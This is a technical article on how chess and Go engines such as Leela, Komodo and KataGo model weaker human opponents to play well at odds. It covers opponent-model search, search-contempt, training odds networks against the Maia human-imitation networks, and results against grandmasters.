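In 1993, two groups independently invented a more general method, opponent-model search. They were Iida and colleagues in Maastricht, and Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa. The method gives the program a second evaluation function, which represents how the opponent judges positions. The program predicts each reply by running a minimax search with the opponent's evaluation. It then scores that reply with its own evaluation. For a position $h$ with the opponent to move, this gives

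$$v(h)=v(h\,m^{*}),\qquad m^{*}=\arg\min_{m}\,v_{\text{opp}}(h\,m)$$

where $h\,m$ is the position after reply $m$, $v$ is the program's own value and $v_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's. Both values measure the program's prospects, so the opponent picks the lowest $v_{\text{opp}}$. At its own turns, the program picks the move with the highest $v$.

In the two-move example, suppose the opponent scores the refutation at 0.6 and the other reply at 0.4. The opponent will choose the other reply, which the program scores at 0.9, so B now has a value of 0.9 and the program plays it. Carmel and Markovitch extended the idea to opponents who have a model of the program, which may itself contain a model of the opponent, and so on.

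The value from opponent-model search is never lower than the minimax value, but the program gets that value only if it predicts the opponent's replies correctly. Iida and colleagues therefore defined two measures. The possible gain is the predicted value minus the minimax value, or 0.4 in the example. The risk is how far the result can fall below the minimax value if the opponent shares the program's evaluation, also 0.4. One of their variants chooses the move with the best ratio of possible gain to risk.

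Donkers found another danger, which remains even if the program predicts every reply correctly. Opponent-model search treats any disagreement between the two evaluations as a mistake by the opponent, but sometimes the program's evaluation is wrong. The program then heads for a position it overrates, and the opponent correctly allows it. Minimax gives some protection because it assumes that the opponent will avoid any position that looks very good for the program, so an overrated position often doesn't affect the choice of move. A program loses this protection when it replaces that unrealistic assumption with a more realistic one.

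The test results were mixed. Donkers ran tournaments in Lines of Action, a game in which players try to connect their pieces, and in bao, an East African board game of sowing and capturing seeds. He compared these tournaments with earlier experiments in checkers and Othello.

| Game | What the program knew about its opponent | Result compared with minimax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of Action | The exact evaluation function | Considerably worse in most cases |
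| Checkers | The exact evaluation function | A small gain, which shrank as both sides searched more |
| Othello | The same evaluation function and a shallower search | A gain of up to 4%, too small to be reliable |
| Bao | The exact evaluation function | Better only with good predictions and extra search depth |

All of these opponents were programs, and in each case the tested program had far better information than anyone has about a person.

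Donkers also returned to the two positions from Browne's games. He gave the chess program Crafty the endgame database and opponent-model search, and had it defend against an ordinary Crafty without the database. The defender could set traps only with moves that did not shorten its defence against best play. In the first position, games averaged 37.4 moves without opponent-model search and lasted longer at every setting with it, up to an average of 42.2. In the second position, games averaged 40.3 moves without it and were significantly shorter at seven of the eleven settings with it.

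From each starting position, every game began with the same moves, and these led to two positions that are mirror images of each other. The two are equivalent under the rules, so the difference in results must come from Crafty's evaluation or from chance (there were only 20 games per setting). In both positions, the search predicted larger gains the further ahead it speculated, and its predictions looked equally promising whether or not the traps worked.

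### Allowing for doubt about the opponent

Donkers's own method, probabilistic opponent-model search, replaces the single model with several possible opponents, each with a probability. One of them always uses the program's evaluation. Suppose the opponent has a 70% chance of misjudging the refutation of move B and a 30% chance of judging it as the program does. B is then worth $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1$, or 0.66. If the chance of misjudging it falls to 40%, B is worth 0.42 and the program plays A.

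Including the program's own evaluation restores some of minimax's protection. In Lines of Action, the new method did better than minimax in two of three tournaments. In bao, it did better than ordinary opponent-model search whenever the program's own evaluation had any weight, and in some cases it beat minimax by a small but significant margin.

The bao experiments also showed that the probabilities that best predicted an opponent's moves were not the ones that won most often. Donkers had expected a program to be able to learn the right probabilities by watching its opponent play. A likely reason for the difference is that the weight on the program's own evaluation both describes the opponent and guards against the program's own errors, so the best weight for winning can be higher than the best weight for prediction. Donkers concluded that opponent-model search was less useful than people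 had hoped, and that it would make a program weaker without careful precautions.

Many programs search to a depth of one move, then two, then three, until time runs out. Gordon and Reda's trappy minimax, from 2006, compares the scores that a reply gets at these different depths, so it needs no separate evaluation function for the opponent. If a reply looks good for the opponent in a shallow search but bad in a deep one, a person who doesn't look far ahead may well play it. The program sometimes chooses a slightly worse move to offer such a reply, provided the possible gain is large. An Othello program named Desdemona reached a higher rating against people on Yahoo! Games with this search than with ordinary minimax.

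Trappy minimax uses the program's own shallow search to model the opponent. The model is crude, but it can distinguish an obvious refutation from a hidden one, which Reibman and Ballard's ranking could not.

### How search-contempt works

Joshi's search-contempt, from April 2025, applies a similar idea to the PUCT search in Leela. Ordinary PUCT makes the simulated opponent stronger as visits accumulate, and search-contempt stops this improvement at a chosen point:

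1. The search begins as ordinary PUCT for both sides.
2. Every position in the tree with the opponent to move has its own count of visits. When the count reaches a limit, $N_{\text{scl}}$, the program stores the share of visits that each reply has had so far.
3. On every later visit to that position, the program picks the opponent's reply at random in those proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be. Joshi calls this step Thompson sampling.
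4. In positions with the engine to move, ordinary PUCT continues to the end.

If reply $a$ had $N_{\text{scl}}(a)$ visits when the count reached the limit, the probability of that reply on each later visit is

$$P(a)=\frac{N_{\text{scl}}(a)}{N_{\text{scl}}}$$

With an enormous limit the shares never freeze, and the search is ordinary PUCT. The default in Joshi's code is a billion.

In the two-move example, suppose the limit is 40, and that 24 of the first 40 visits to move B go to the harmless reply and 16 to the refutation. By then ordinary PUCT rates the refutation as the better reply, so assume that it sends every later visit there. Search-contempt still sends about 60% of later visits to the harmless reply.

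| Visits to move B | Value of B in ordinary PUCT | Value of B in search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.29 | about 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | about 0.58 |

After 40 visits, both searches rank B above A, which is worth 0.5. With more visits, ordinary PUCT switches to A, while search-contempt stays with B.

The first row also bears on an argument among chess programmers about whether Leela's search assumes weak play from its opponent. In the forum thread *Is it fair to say Lc0's search is based on the assumption*, one participant answered that it assumes perfect play. That is right for a long search, but in a short one the average value still includes many visits to weak replies, so ordinary PUCT slightly favours moves that set traps, though it wasn't designed to.

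### Why deeper search made Leela worse at queen odds

In Joshi's queen-odds games, ordinary PUCT got worse when the search went deep, but search-contempt kept improving. The table gives Leela's percentage of wins against the fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary PUCT | Search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

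By the time ordinary PUCT has searched 20,000 positions, it has refuted most of the tricks and rates them below quiet moves that lose slowly. Leela then plays the quiet moves, although a person who is a queen ahead would find them much easier to answer. Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela odds bots on the chess site Lichess, gave much the same explanation in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (2025).

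With search-contempt, the simulated opponent stays as weak when the engine searches 20,000 positions as when it searches 800, and the engine uses the extra search to find the best way to beat that opponent.

Before search-contempt, the bots' operators dealt with the problem by limiting how many positions Leela searched per move. Joshi gives the best limits as about 800 at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. It makes sense that the limit rises as the handicap shrinks, because an engine that is only a knight down has more to lose when a trap fails and so benefits more from accurate play. Opponents at knight odds are probably also stronger and find more of the refutations.

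The table is good evidence that freezing the replies helps, because the two searches use similar computing power at 800 positions but their results differ by about 23 percentage points. It's weaker evidence of how much the method helps against people. Joshi does not identify the fixed opponent, give the number of games or separate draws from losses.

There is some evidence from play against people. Kaufman announced on 27 February 2025 that the four standard odds bots had switched to search-contempt. Tests against other bots had shown a substantial improvement at all four handicaps, and he called the first results against people promising. Joshi later reported a gain of around 150 Elo points against people online, which by the usual formula would raise an expected score of 50% to about 70%. In the *LeelaQueenOdds* notes for the queen-odds network, notune puts the gain at 200 points but doesn't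 specify the opponents. None of these reports gives the number of games played. Search-contempt seems fairly sure to help, but the size of the gain against people is uncertain.

### Tricks that lose to a good reply

Search-contempt can still choose a move that ruins a good position. In Joshi's example, from a game that Leela played against itself with a limit of five visits, the position was level and ordinary PUCT preferred a sound rook move, but search-contempt advanced a pawn. The network at first rated the new position as equal, at 0.004 on its scale from −1 to +1. A thorough search put it at −0.82, an expected score of about 9%. Five visits were too few to find the refutation, so the frozen replies mostly left it out.

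Joshi regards such moves as useful for training. Decisive games are rare in ordinary self-play, but when both sides used search-contempt with a limit of five, they became about as common as draws. At a limit of one, they outnumbered draws by more than two to one. The games were full of sacrifices, trapped pieces and stalemate tricks, because each side chose moves that relied on the other making mistakes, and many of those moves were unsound.

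AlphaZero instead varies its training games by choosing some moves at random, which also lowers the standard of play. Joshi adjusted the two methods to produce the same proportion of decisive games and then played them against each other. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Joshi therefore proposes using search-contempt to train new engines with much less computation, because its games would include the positions that the network misjudges. The match shows that search-contempt produces higher-quality games than random move selection, but Joshi did not train a network to test the proposal.

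### Later changes

The developers' later work on the odds bots has mostly dealt with the blunders caused by a low limit. In August 2025, Joshi, under the username amjshl (2025), proposed a setting that controls how strongly the frozen shares are concentrated on the most-visited replies. He suggested that it might reduce some of the bots' blunders, but recommended leaving it at its neutral value.

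A larger change divides the visits between two kinds of search. In Kaufman's December 2025 thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developer Kolby Mcgowan explained that some visits now go to ordinary PUCT, to prevent most blunders, and the rest go to sampling from the frozen replies. The share of sampling grows as the search continues. Donkers made a similar compromise by mixing a fallible opponent with one who judges as well as the program does.

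The compromise has partly brought back the earlier problem. Mcgowan wrote that the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops choosing trick moves, presumably because the ordinary visits keep finding the good replies. He mentioned one idea from work on beating the Go program KataGo. A separate network that imitates people would run its own small search wherever the opponent is to move, so its replies could not use what the engine's larger search had already found.

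### Whose mistakes the search predicts

The notes to Joshi's code, amjshl's *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, interpret the limit as the number of positions the opponent searches, so a stronger opponent calls for a higher limit. The recommended limits for queen odds are small. The example in the notes uses 28, and notune recommends 40 when Leela has White and 32 when it has Black, while Leela itself searches a total of 15,000 and 12,000 positions respectively.

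This is a more detailed opponent model than a contempt setting, because the predicted mistakes depend on the position. But these are the mistakes Leela's own network would make in a very short search. A person may immediately see a refutation that the network takes 100 visits to find, or may miss one that the network finds right away. The search itself does not represent fatigue, time pressure or a particular player's habits.

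PUCT gives some visits to poor replies simply to explore them, so the frozen shares are not measured probabilities either. Suppose Leela is in a lost position and could give up a rook, and 38 of the 40 visits to the opponent's replies go to the obvious recapture. The search then gives a 5% chance that the opponent doesn't recapture. If keeping the rook would make Leela's position worth 0.6, that chance alone adds 0.03 to the move's value, which is more than the 0.02 of a slow defence in the earlier table. Leela would give up the rook, although hardly anyone would fail to take it.

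The frozen replies therefore resemble human play only as closely as the network that suggests them does. The current odds bots use networks trained on games against an engine that imitates strong human play, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Mcgowan says the human-imitating engine always has the extra piece in those games, so the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other.

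## Training a network against imitations of human players

A network that has played only copies of itself suggests the replies a very strong player would make, so the developers of the odds bots changed the training games. In each game, Leela starts without a piece and plays against a second network that imitates people.

### Maia and its successors

A human-imitation network learns to predict the moves people play, including their mistakes. The best-known one in chess is Maia, which has the same basic design as Leela but learns from games between people on Lichess. For each position, training raises the probability the policy gives to the move the player chose. Maia Chess' *maia v1* describes nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, with 12 million games for each.

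Maia's developers made separate versions for different rating levels because weak engines don't make the same mistakes as weak human players. They had compared Leela networks of different strengths with players of different ratings. As the players' ratings rose, each network matched their moves either steadily more often or steadily less often, so none was typical of one level. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts the exact move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for versions of Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

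Maia-2 replaced the nine versions with a single network in 2024. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), the network takes the position and both players' rating categories as inputs, so it can predict both a beginner's move and an expert's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) then introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier networks on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

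| Network | Uses earlier moves or positions | Moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Yes | 57.1% |

No network can predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because players at the same level choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of them choose one move and 40% choose another, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time.

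The table also counts only each network's first choice. To set a trap, an engine needs to estimate how likely the less common replies are. A network that correctly gives a blunder a 30% chance scores nothing for that estimate, although it may determine whether the trap is worth setting.

### Turning a self-play network into an odds network

For about a year, the Leela odds bots relied on contempt alone. Then volunteers, most of whom go by screen names, began to train networks for particular handicaps. Kaufman says that these turned out to be much stronger than Leela with contempt. He and Mcgowan describe a procedure with roughly these steps:

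1. The developers start from a strong Leela network that learned normal chess through self-play.
2. They have a Leela network play a large number of games without a certain piece, against a human-imitation network that has all its pieces. The two sides never swap colours.
3. They fine-tune the starting network, which means that they continue its training on the new games.
4. They test the result against other human-imitation networks and adjust the search settings for each handicap.

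Early odds networks needed about 100,000 training games, and recent ones have used 400,000 or more, which is still few for this kind of training. Kaufman estimates that starting from a random network would take millions of games, although it might produce a stronger player.

The opponents have varied too. For the queen-odds network released in November 2024, notune used Maia 1900 to generate the training games and a stronger imitator, Maia 2200, for testing. The team also used two networks called Elite 1 and Elite 2, and later trained its own imitators. Leela Chess Zero's existing configuration with contempt played the other side in the first knight-odds games. Mcgowan says an odds network can also play that side, so one odds network can produce the games that train the next.

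Unlike contempt, fine-tuning changes Leela's policy directly. The Leela Chess Zero project reported that the fine-tuned network needed to search fewer positions to choose reasonable moves, and that it played better when several pieces were missing.

Some of what a network learns at one handicap seems to carry over to others. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, July 2025) announced a network trained for rook odds. It was no better at rook odds than the existing network, but it replaced the bot's queen-odds network at handicaps such as two knights, two bishops, or a rook and a knight. At these handicaps, it performed about 100 Elo points better than its predecessor against bots that simulate people.

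### The human-move predictor inside the odds network

Because the colours are fixed, the network learns human play for one side, and Mcgowan says that the search can then look for moves that people are likely to miss. The network can learn human play because the self-play training rule moves its policy towards whatever moves the training games contain. In self-play, those moves all come from Leela's own search, but in an odds game Leela plays one side and the human-imitation network plays the other.

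Over many similar positions, the policy approaches the frequencies of the imitator's moves. If the imitator finds the only good reply to a certain kind of trap 70% of the time, training moves the policy towards 0.7 for that reply and 0.3 for the others combined. The 0.7 estimates $q$, the chance of a refutation. Search-contempt keeps the weaker replies in the search.

The value output also changes, because it approaches the average result of the training games, which are now between a strong player and an imitation of a weaker one. If Leela wins 45 of 100 training games from the queen-odds start, loses 45 and draws 10, the average is 0. A network trained by ordinary self-play should value the same position near −1.

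The released queen-odds network evaluates its starting position as completely equal, so notune warns against using it to analyse normal positions or play normal chess. The evaluation is objectively wrong, but it may be about right for a game against Maia 1900.

The network's trouble playing Black is another sign that it has learned two kinds of play. White is always the stronger side in the training games, so when Leela has Black, a special version of the program reverses the colours before passing a position to the network. According to notune, this is the only way to get reasonable play from the network as Black. Without the reversal, the network would presumably suggest human moves for Leela and Leela's moves for the person.

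The reversal may not be a perfect fix. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites statistics from fast games in March and April 2025. To break even with the queen-odds bot, an opponent needed a Lichess rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when Leela had Black, a difference of 160 points. The Leela project estimates that having White is normally worth about 100 points in odds chess. Some of the remaining 60 could come from the reversal, because Leela's side then moves second from the starting position, which never happens in training. But the 100-point estimate is rough, so this is weak evidence.

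There is good reason, then, to think that the odds network contains a predictor of human moves, but how accurate it is remains unclear. The developers' accounts include no figures for how often it predicts a person's reply in an odds game, and it learned from Maia and similar networks, which are imperfect predictors. Those networks learned from normal games, in which a player rarely has an extra queen while nearly all the other pieces are still on the board, so their moves in such positions may not closely resemble a person's.

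### What the predictor leaves out

**The individual opponent.** The developers train networks for particular handicaps rather than particular people, so at queen odds a club player and a grandmaster face the same predictions. Players have recognisable styles, and Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that identified individuals from just a few of their games. But style may not often change the most likely move. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) fine-tuned Maia-2 on individual players, which raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. The paper treats this as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of style. An engine could benefit greatly from exploiting a player who falls for one kind of trap twice as often as other people, even if that tendency has little effect on average accuracy.

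Most human-imitation networks do not take a player's remaining time as an input. Maia-3's training excludes moves made after a player has dropped below 30 seconds. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a network on 117 million Lichess games with the remaining time as an input. This input raised the network's accuracy by 2.38 percentage points and helped at every rating level.

An odds network couldn't learn about time trouble from Maia, even if it had a clock input, because Maia's moves don't depend on the clock. Leela still benefits when people run short of time, since a position with one good reply is harder to play with five seconds left. But the network can't complicate the position just as the opponent's time runs out.

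Maia and Maia-2 predict each move from the current position alone. In Otter, adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 points. Kumar S attributes this partly to momentum, such as the different state of mind of a player who has just blundered. A simpler explanation may be that the last few moves show which piece has just moved and what the player was planning, which both help to predict the reply. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven previous positions helped substantially, but adding 31 brought no significant further gain, which fits the simpler explanation better. Otter's gains were also measured against a position-only version with an accuracy of about 47.6%, so part of the improvement may reflect how weak that version was.

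The bots do not learn between games. In July 2025, Pablo Restrepo, who plays mostly one-minute games, reported that he had played the queen-odds bot 9,089 times. In the thread about that bot, Restrepo (2025) describes plans he has worked out, such as exchanging Leela's knights even when this leaves weak diagonals. Leela does not get better at countering such a plan until the developers replace the network or change its settings.

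Human-imitation networks also have little data on grandmaster play. The knight-odds bot needs good predictions of such play, because Leela Chess Zero rates the bot at or above the level of a strong grandmaster. Maia-3's training puts all games above 2600 into one group, which has no more data than any 100-point band. *Matilda* (2026) tested rating inputs above 2600. In one middlegame position, raising the input from 2600 to 3200 lowered the probability of the top move from 0.65 to 0.27. The paper concludes that the training data can't support such a change.

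### How real people influence the odds bots

People affect the odds networks mainly through the human-imitation networks. Maia learned from games played by millions of Lichess players, and then played the human side in the odds games. A habit that many players share can reach the odds networks this way only if Maia learned it.

The developers add their own knowledge. Kaufman, a grandmaster, writes and updates the bots' opening book, a list of moves to play at the start of a game. He also tunes the settings for each new network and handicap, and decides which networks and search changes to use. He tests them mostly against human-imitation networks of suitable strength.

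The training and the tests use similar opponents. If all the imitators share a weakness that people don't have, an odds network can learn to exploit it and get better test results without playing any better against people. Training against Maia 1900 and testing against Maia 2200 gives only limited protection against this.

A larger queen-odds network that went into use in December 2025 had gained about 50 Elo points in tests against bots. Kaufman wrote that early results against people seemed to confirm a similar or larger gain. These preliminary results are some evidence that progress against imitators carries over to people.

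Both kinds of test can miss rare failures. Restrepo posted a game in which Leela gave away a bishop on move 9 for no apparent reason. Kaufman replied that the team picks networks by their test scores, which won't reveal a flaw that appears in perhaps one game in a thousand.

By 6 December 2025, the bots had played a million games on Lichess, 698,000 of them at queen odds. That is more than enough to train an odds network, and unlike games against Maia, these games show real people playing Leela with an extra piece and a clock running. They seem to have influenced which networks the developers chose, but the developers do not appear to have trained on them. When a forum member asked how the team generates its training data, Kaufman and Mcgowan both described only games against human-imitation networks.

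The team doesn't explain this choice. One practical difficulty is that a few enthusiasts, such as Restrepo, account for thousands of games each, so a network trained on all the games would learn too much about how those few people play. Generated games also let the developers choose the opponent's strength and produce as many games as they need.

### KataGo's handicap training

The Go program KataGo learned handicap play without any human games. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. KataGo's developer, lightvector, explained the method in *KataGo new run* in January 2020. In a small share of the self-play games, one copy of KataGo searches more than the other, but its opponent starts with either handicap stones or a large number of points. An extra input to the network indicates which side searches more.

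The network learns from game results that the side with more search wins more often than the position alone would suggest, especially in complicated positions. Its policy then becomes more aggressive for the stronger side and more solid for the weaker side. In an actual handicap game, KataGo searches normally and only the extra input changes. Leela's contempt formula has a built-in assumption about how much a complicated position favours the stronger player, whereas KataGo learns this from its training games.

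The training changed how KataGo opened handicap games. Earlier versions began by invading all four corners, which settles the corners early. The new version stopped doing this, though it still tended to invade in even games. lightvector guessed that the early invasions made handicap games too easy for the weaker player.

KataGo's weaker side always tries to play its best. Both sides use the same network, so if the stronger side finds a trick that works every time, the weaker side learns to avoid it. Strategies survive if they remain hard to answer with less search. People also calculate less than engines do, so such strategies should work against many kinds of human player. But this training can't teach KataGo that people overlook a certain shape or follow a popular opening sequence too rigidly. Even with little search, KataGo is stronger than a high-ranking amateur by lightvector's estimate,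 so it doesn't learn to expect a beginner's mistakes.

Maia doesn't change while an odds network trains against it, so a trick that works against Maia keeps working. Leela can therefore learn to exploit mistakes that are typical of people. It can also learn to exploit Maia's own defects, and the resulting play may look identical.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, argues that Leela chooses odd pawn structures because people have little experience with them. But Maia learned from those people's games, so such structures are rare in its training data too. Leela may have learned to choose positions that confuse Maia, and these may confuse people for a similar reason. Games against people, unlike more games against Maia, could show how often the same positions confuse both.

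In July 2024, KataGo's developers also released a network that predicts human moves, trained on games by human players of all ranks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists it separately from the networks for normal play. The main program still learns from self-play, and in April 2026 KataGo began using a new, stronger network to generate the games it learns from.

KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, a technical guide, suggests an experimental way to combine the two networks in handicap games. The human network guides about 80% of the visits in positions where the opponent is to move, and KataGo's main network evaluates the results. This resembles opponent-model search. To avoid expecting absurd mistakes, the method reduces visits to human moves that lose too much. The guide warns that the method might still backfire by working "too" well, and it gives no match results.

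The human network takes the opponent's rank as a setting, so a user can prepare KataGo for a beginner in one game and an expert in the next. Leela's operators can change how much the simulated opponent searches, but they have to train another network to imitate different human play.

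## What the odds engines have achieved against people

Between 2020 and 2022, grandmasters comfortably beat the engine Komodo when it started without a knight. By 2025, Leela was starting without a rook and beating some of the world's best players in fast games. Its results depend heavily on both the time control and the handicap.

In chess, a time control of 15+10 gives each player 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds for each move. Games at 1+0 are called bullet, games at about 3+2 or 5+3 are blitz, 15+10 is rapid, and 60+30 or longer is classical. The Leela bots usually move within a second or two at any time control, so extra time mostly helps the person.

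### Komodo's matches at knight odds

In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games at 15+10 against Komodo, which gave him knight odds. About three quarters of the predictions before the match favoured the computer, according to Doggers in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*. Smerdon lost the first game after blundering in the opening, then won the other five. He traded pieces at the right moments and won endgames with his extra material, one of them after more than a hundred moves.

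A newer version, Komodo Dragon, lost 6–3 to Anthony Wirig and 4–2 to both Eugene Perelshteyn and Ben Finegold, according to *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024). Komodo scored 8 points from 27 games (30%) over four matches at 15+10, including these three. Its opponents were not elite grandmasters. In *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*, Kaufman (2022) explained that he looked for players rated at about the level needed to earn the title, which is 2500 for a grandmaster.

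In *Komodo vs Smerdon*, Smerdon recalls practising against the Leela networks of the time and finding them much weaker than other engines when giving odds. This fits the earlier point that networks learn little about lost positions from self-play.

### Two similar grandmasters, nine months apart

In 2024, Leela's developers arranged knight-odds matches with two grandmasters of almost the same rating. David Navara played against an ordinary Leela network that used the engine's contempt setting, and Awonder Liang played against a network trained for knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results, including separate scores for the games at the 3+2 time control.

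| | Navara, March 2024 | Liang, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FIDE rating | 2669 | 2687 |
| Time control at the start | 5+3 | 10+5 |
| Player's result, all games | 6 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |
| Player's result at 3+2 | 4 wins, 1 draw, 1 loss | 0 wins, 4 draws, 6 losses |
| Player's score at 3+2 | 75% | 20% |

The overall results are hard to compare because the time controls changed during both matches. Navara won his first two games easily and then shortened the time control, at one point to 3+1, to give Leela a better chance. Liang started with more time, and he won one and drew three of his four games at slower time controls.

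At 3+2, the usual Elo formula puts Navara about 190 points above his opponent and Liang about 240 below his. The difference of roughly 430 points is based on only six games for one player and ten for the other, so it could easily be off by 200, but it is too large to be mostly luck.

Other things besides the network changed between the Navara and Liang matches. The bot that played Navara used a short opening book for variety, and Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, wrote that he would update the book before Liang played. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and worked out a solid way to develop his pieces in every game. Liang had less chance to prepare this way because the version of the network he faced was first used for his match.

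The new training is the most likely main cause of the improvement, but the 430 points also include the effects of the opening book, the preparation and any difference between the two players. Hardware probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the bot that played Navara ran on four powerful graphics cards. Search-contempt doesn't either, since the bots adopted it only in February 2025. Liang probably wasn't just having a bad day, because other top grandmasters did about as badly against the new bot at 3+2 after the match, according to Leela Chess Zero.

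### Results with the odds networks

Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman had already lost an unofficial Lichess match to a specialised Leela network, which scored 83%. Komodo scored 30% in its match with the same handicap and time control. The table lists the Lenderman match and the main results that followed, with Leela's points first.

| Opponent | Date | Leela's handicap | Time control | Games | Score |
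| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 18 | 15–3 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 8 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 9 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 16 | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 14 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 31 | 22–9 |
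| Felix Xie | March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 57 | 32–25 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 34 | 14–20 |

Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, had advised IBM for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. He won his first two games against Leela, lost one later and drew the other five. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's account that the team raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move after the first day. Leela scored half a point in the three games before the change and three points in the five after it, which Kaufman said could be a coincidence. When someone suggested that moving so quickly had handicapped Leela, Kaufman replied that tests showed more time would have hurt it, presumably because a longer search would find the refutations of its own tricks.

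Leela's results also depended on which knight it gave up. White's knights start on b1 (queen's side) and g1 (king's side). Leela broke even against Benjamin without the g1 knight but struggled without the b1 knight. Nakamura played only games in which Leela lacked the g1 knight, so he had the harder task. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first game and later lost ten in a row. Even so, he did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without a win. Kaufman thought Nakamura and Leela would be evenly matched at 10+5 (ten minutes each, plus five seconds per move).

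Nakamura expected the extra rook to matter more than it did. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, notes that Nakamura lost even though he had White in eight of the fourteen games. The bot was running on faster hardware by then, though Kaufman thought this helped only a little.

The usual piece values exaggerate the gap between a knight and a rook at the start of a game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts a missing knight at about 3 times the value of the pawn in front of the king's bishop, a missing rook at 4 and a missing queen at 8. The usual values of 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen apply to endgames. A rook spends the opening shut in a corner, so Leela can often create threats before the opponent's extra rook comes into play.

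A missing queen is a much greater handicap, but Leela still often wins at 1+0. Between November 2024 and late January 2025, Leela won 338 games at queen odds against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, drew 50 and lost 58. Nakamura later drew a bullet match at the same odds.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games against Leela. Leela played without its queen, and its opponents played without their queenside knight. Leela used a network trained for rook odds because nobody had trained one for this handicap. It scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3+0 (three minutes per player) and similar time controls, so the organisers allowed 3+1, which adds one second per move. Strong players then played more than 400 games at 3+1. Xiong, a grandmaster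 rated above 2700 in blitz, was the only one to win more games than he lost, and he had a losing record on his first day. A similar challenge with two missing knights opened on 21 March.

### Rook odds at a classical time control

The Jerusalem event on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test than most online games. The players played at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. They had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds, and Leela won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5.

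The opponents' average FIDE rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating (the rating that would predict the result) of 2321. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

Leela Chess Zero won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9 at rook odds against members of the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909. The gap of about 600 Elo between blitz and classical chess is larger than the usual estimate of 500, and the Leela project concluded that handicaps make thinking time matter more.

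The evidence for that last step is weak, because the two groups of opponents were very different. If only the 17 games against titled players are counted, Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem rises to 2417. The gap is then about 490 points, close to the usual estimate. Thinking time clearly makes a large difference at rook odds, but perhaps no more than it does in ordinary chess.

The project estimates that a classical match would be even against an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds or 2600 at knight odds. The knight-odds estimate is more speculative because it is based on little more than the Benjamin match and two games in Jerusalem.

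### How Leela comes back

When giving odds, Leela often keeps pieces on the board by refusing exchanges, even when this makes its position objectively worse. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid a trade, a move that a player of Leela's strength would probably punish.

Some of the odds engines' success does not depend on the opponent being human. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 to 8 in material is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. He believes the odds bots would also do better than ordinary engines when giving odds to other engines, though by a smaller margin than against bots that imitate people. If he is right, some of what looks like knowledge of human weaknesses is good technique for the side with less material.

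Leela sometimes exchanges pieces. In a game that Sadler analyses, it traded off its opponent's active pieces and used its pawns to restrict the ones that remained. The opponent still had extra material, but much of it had no useful squares to move to.

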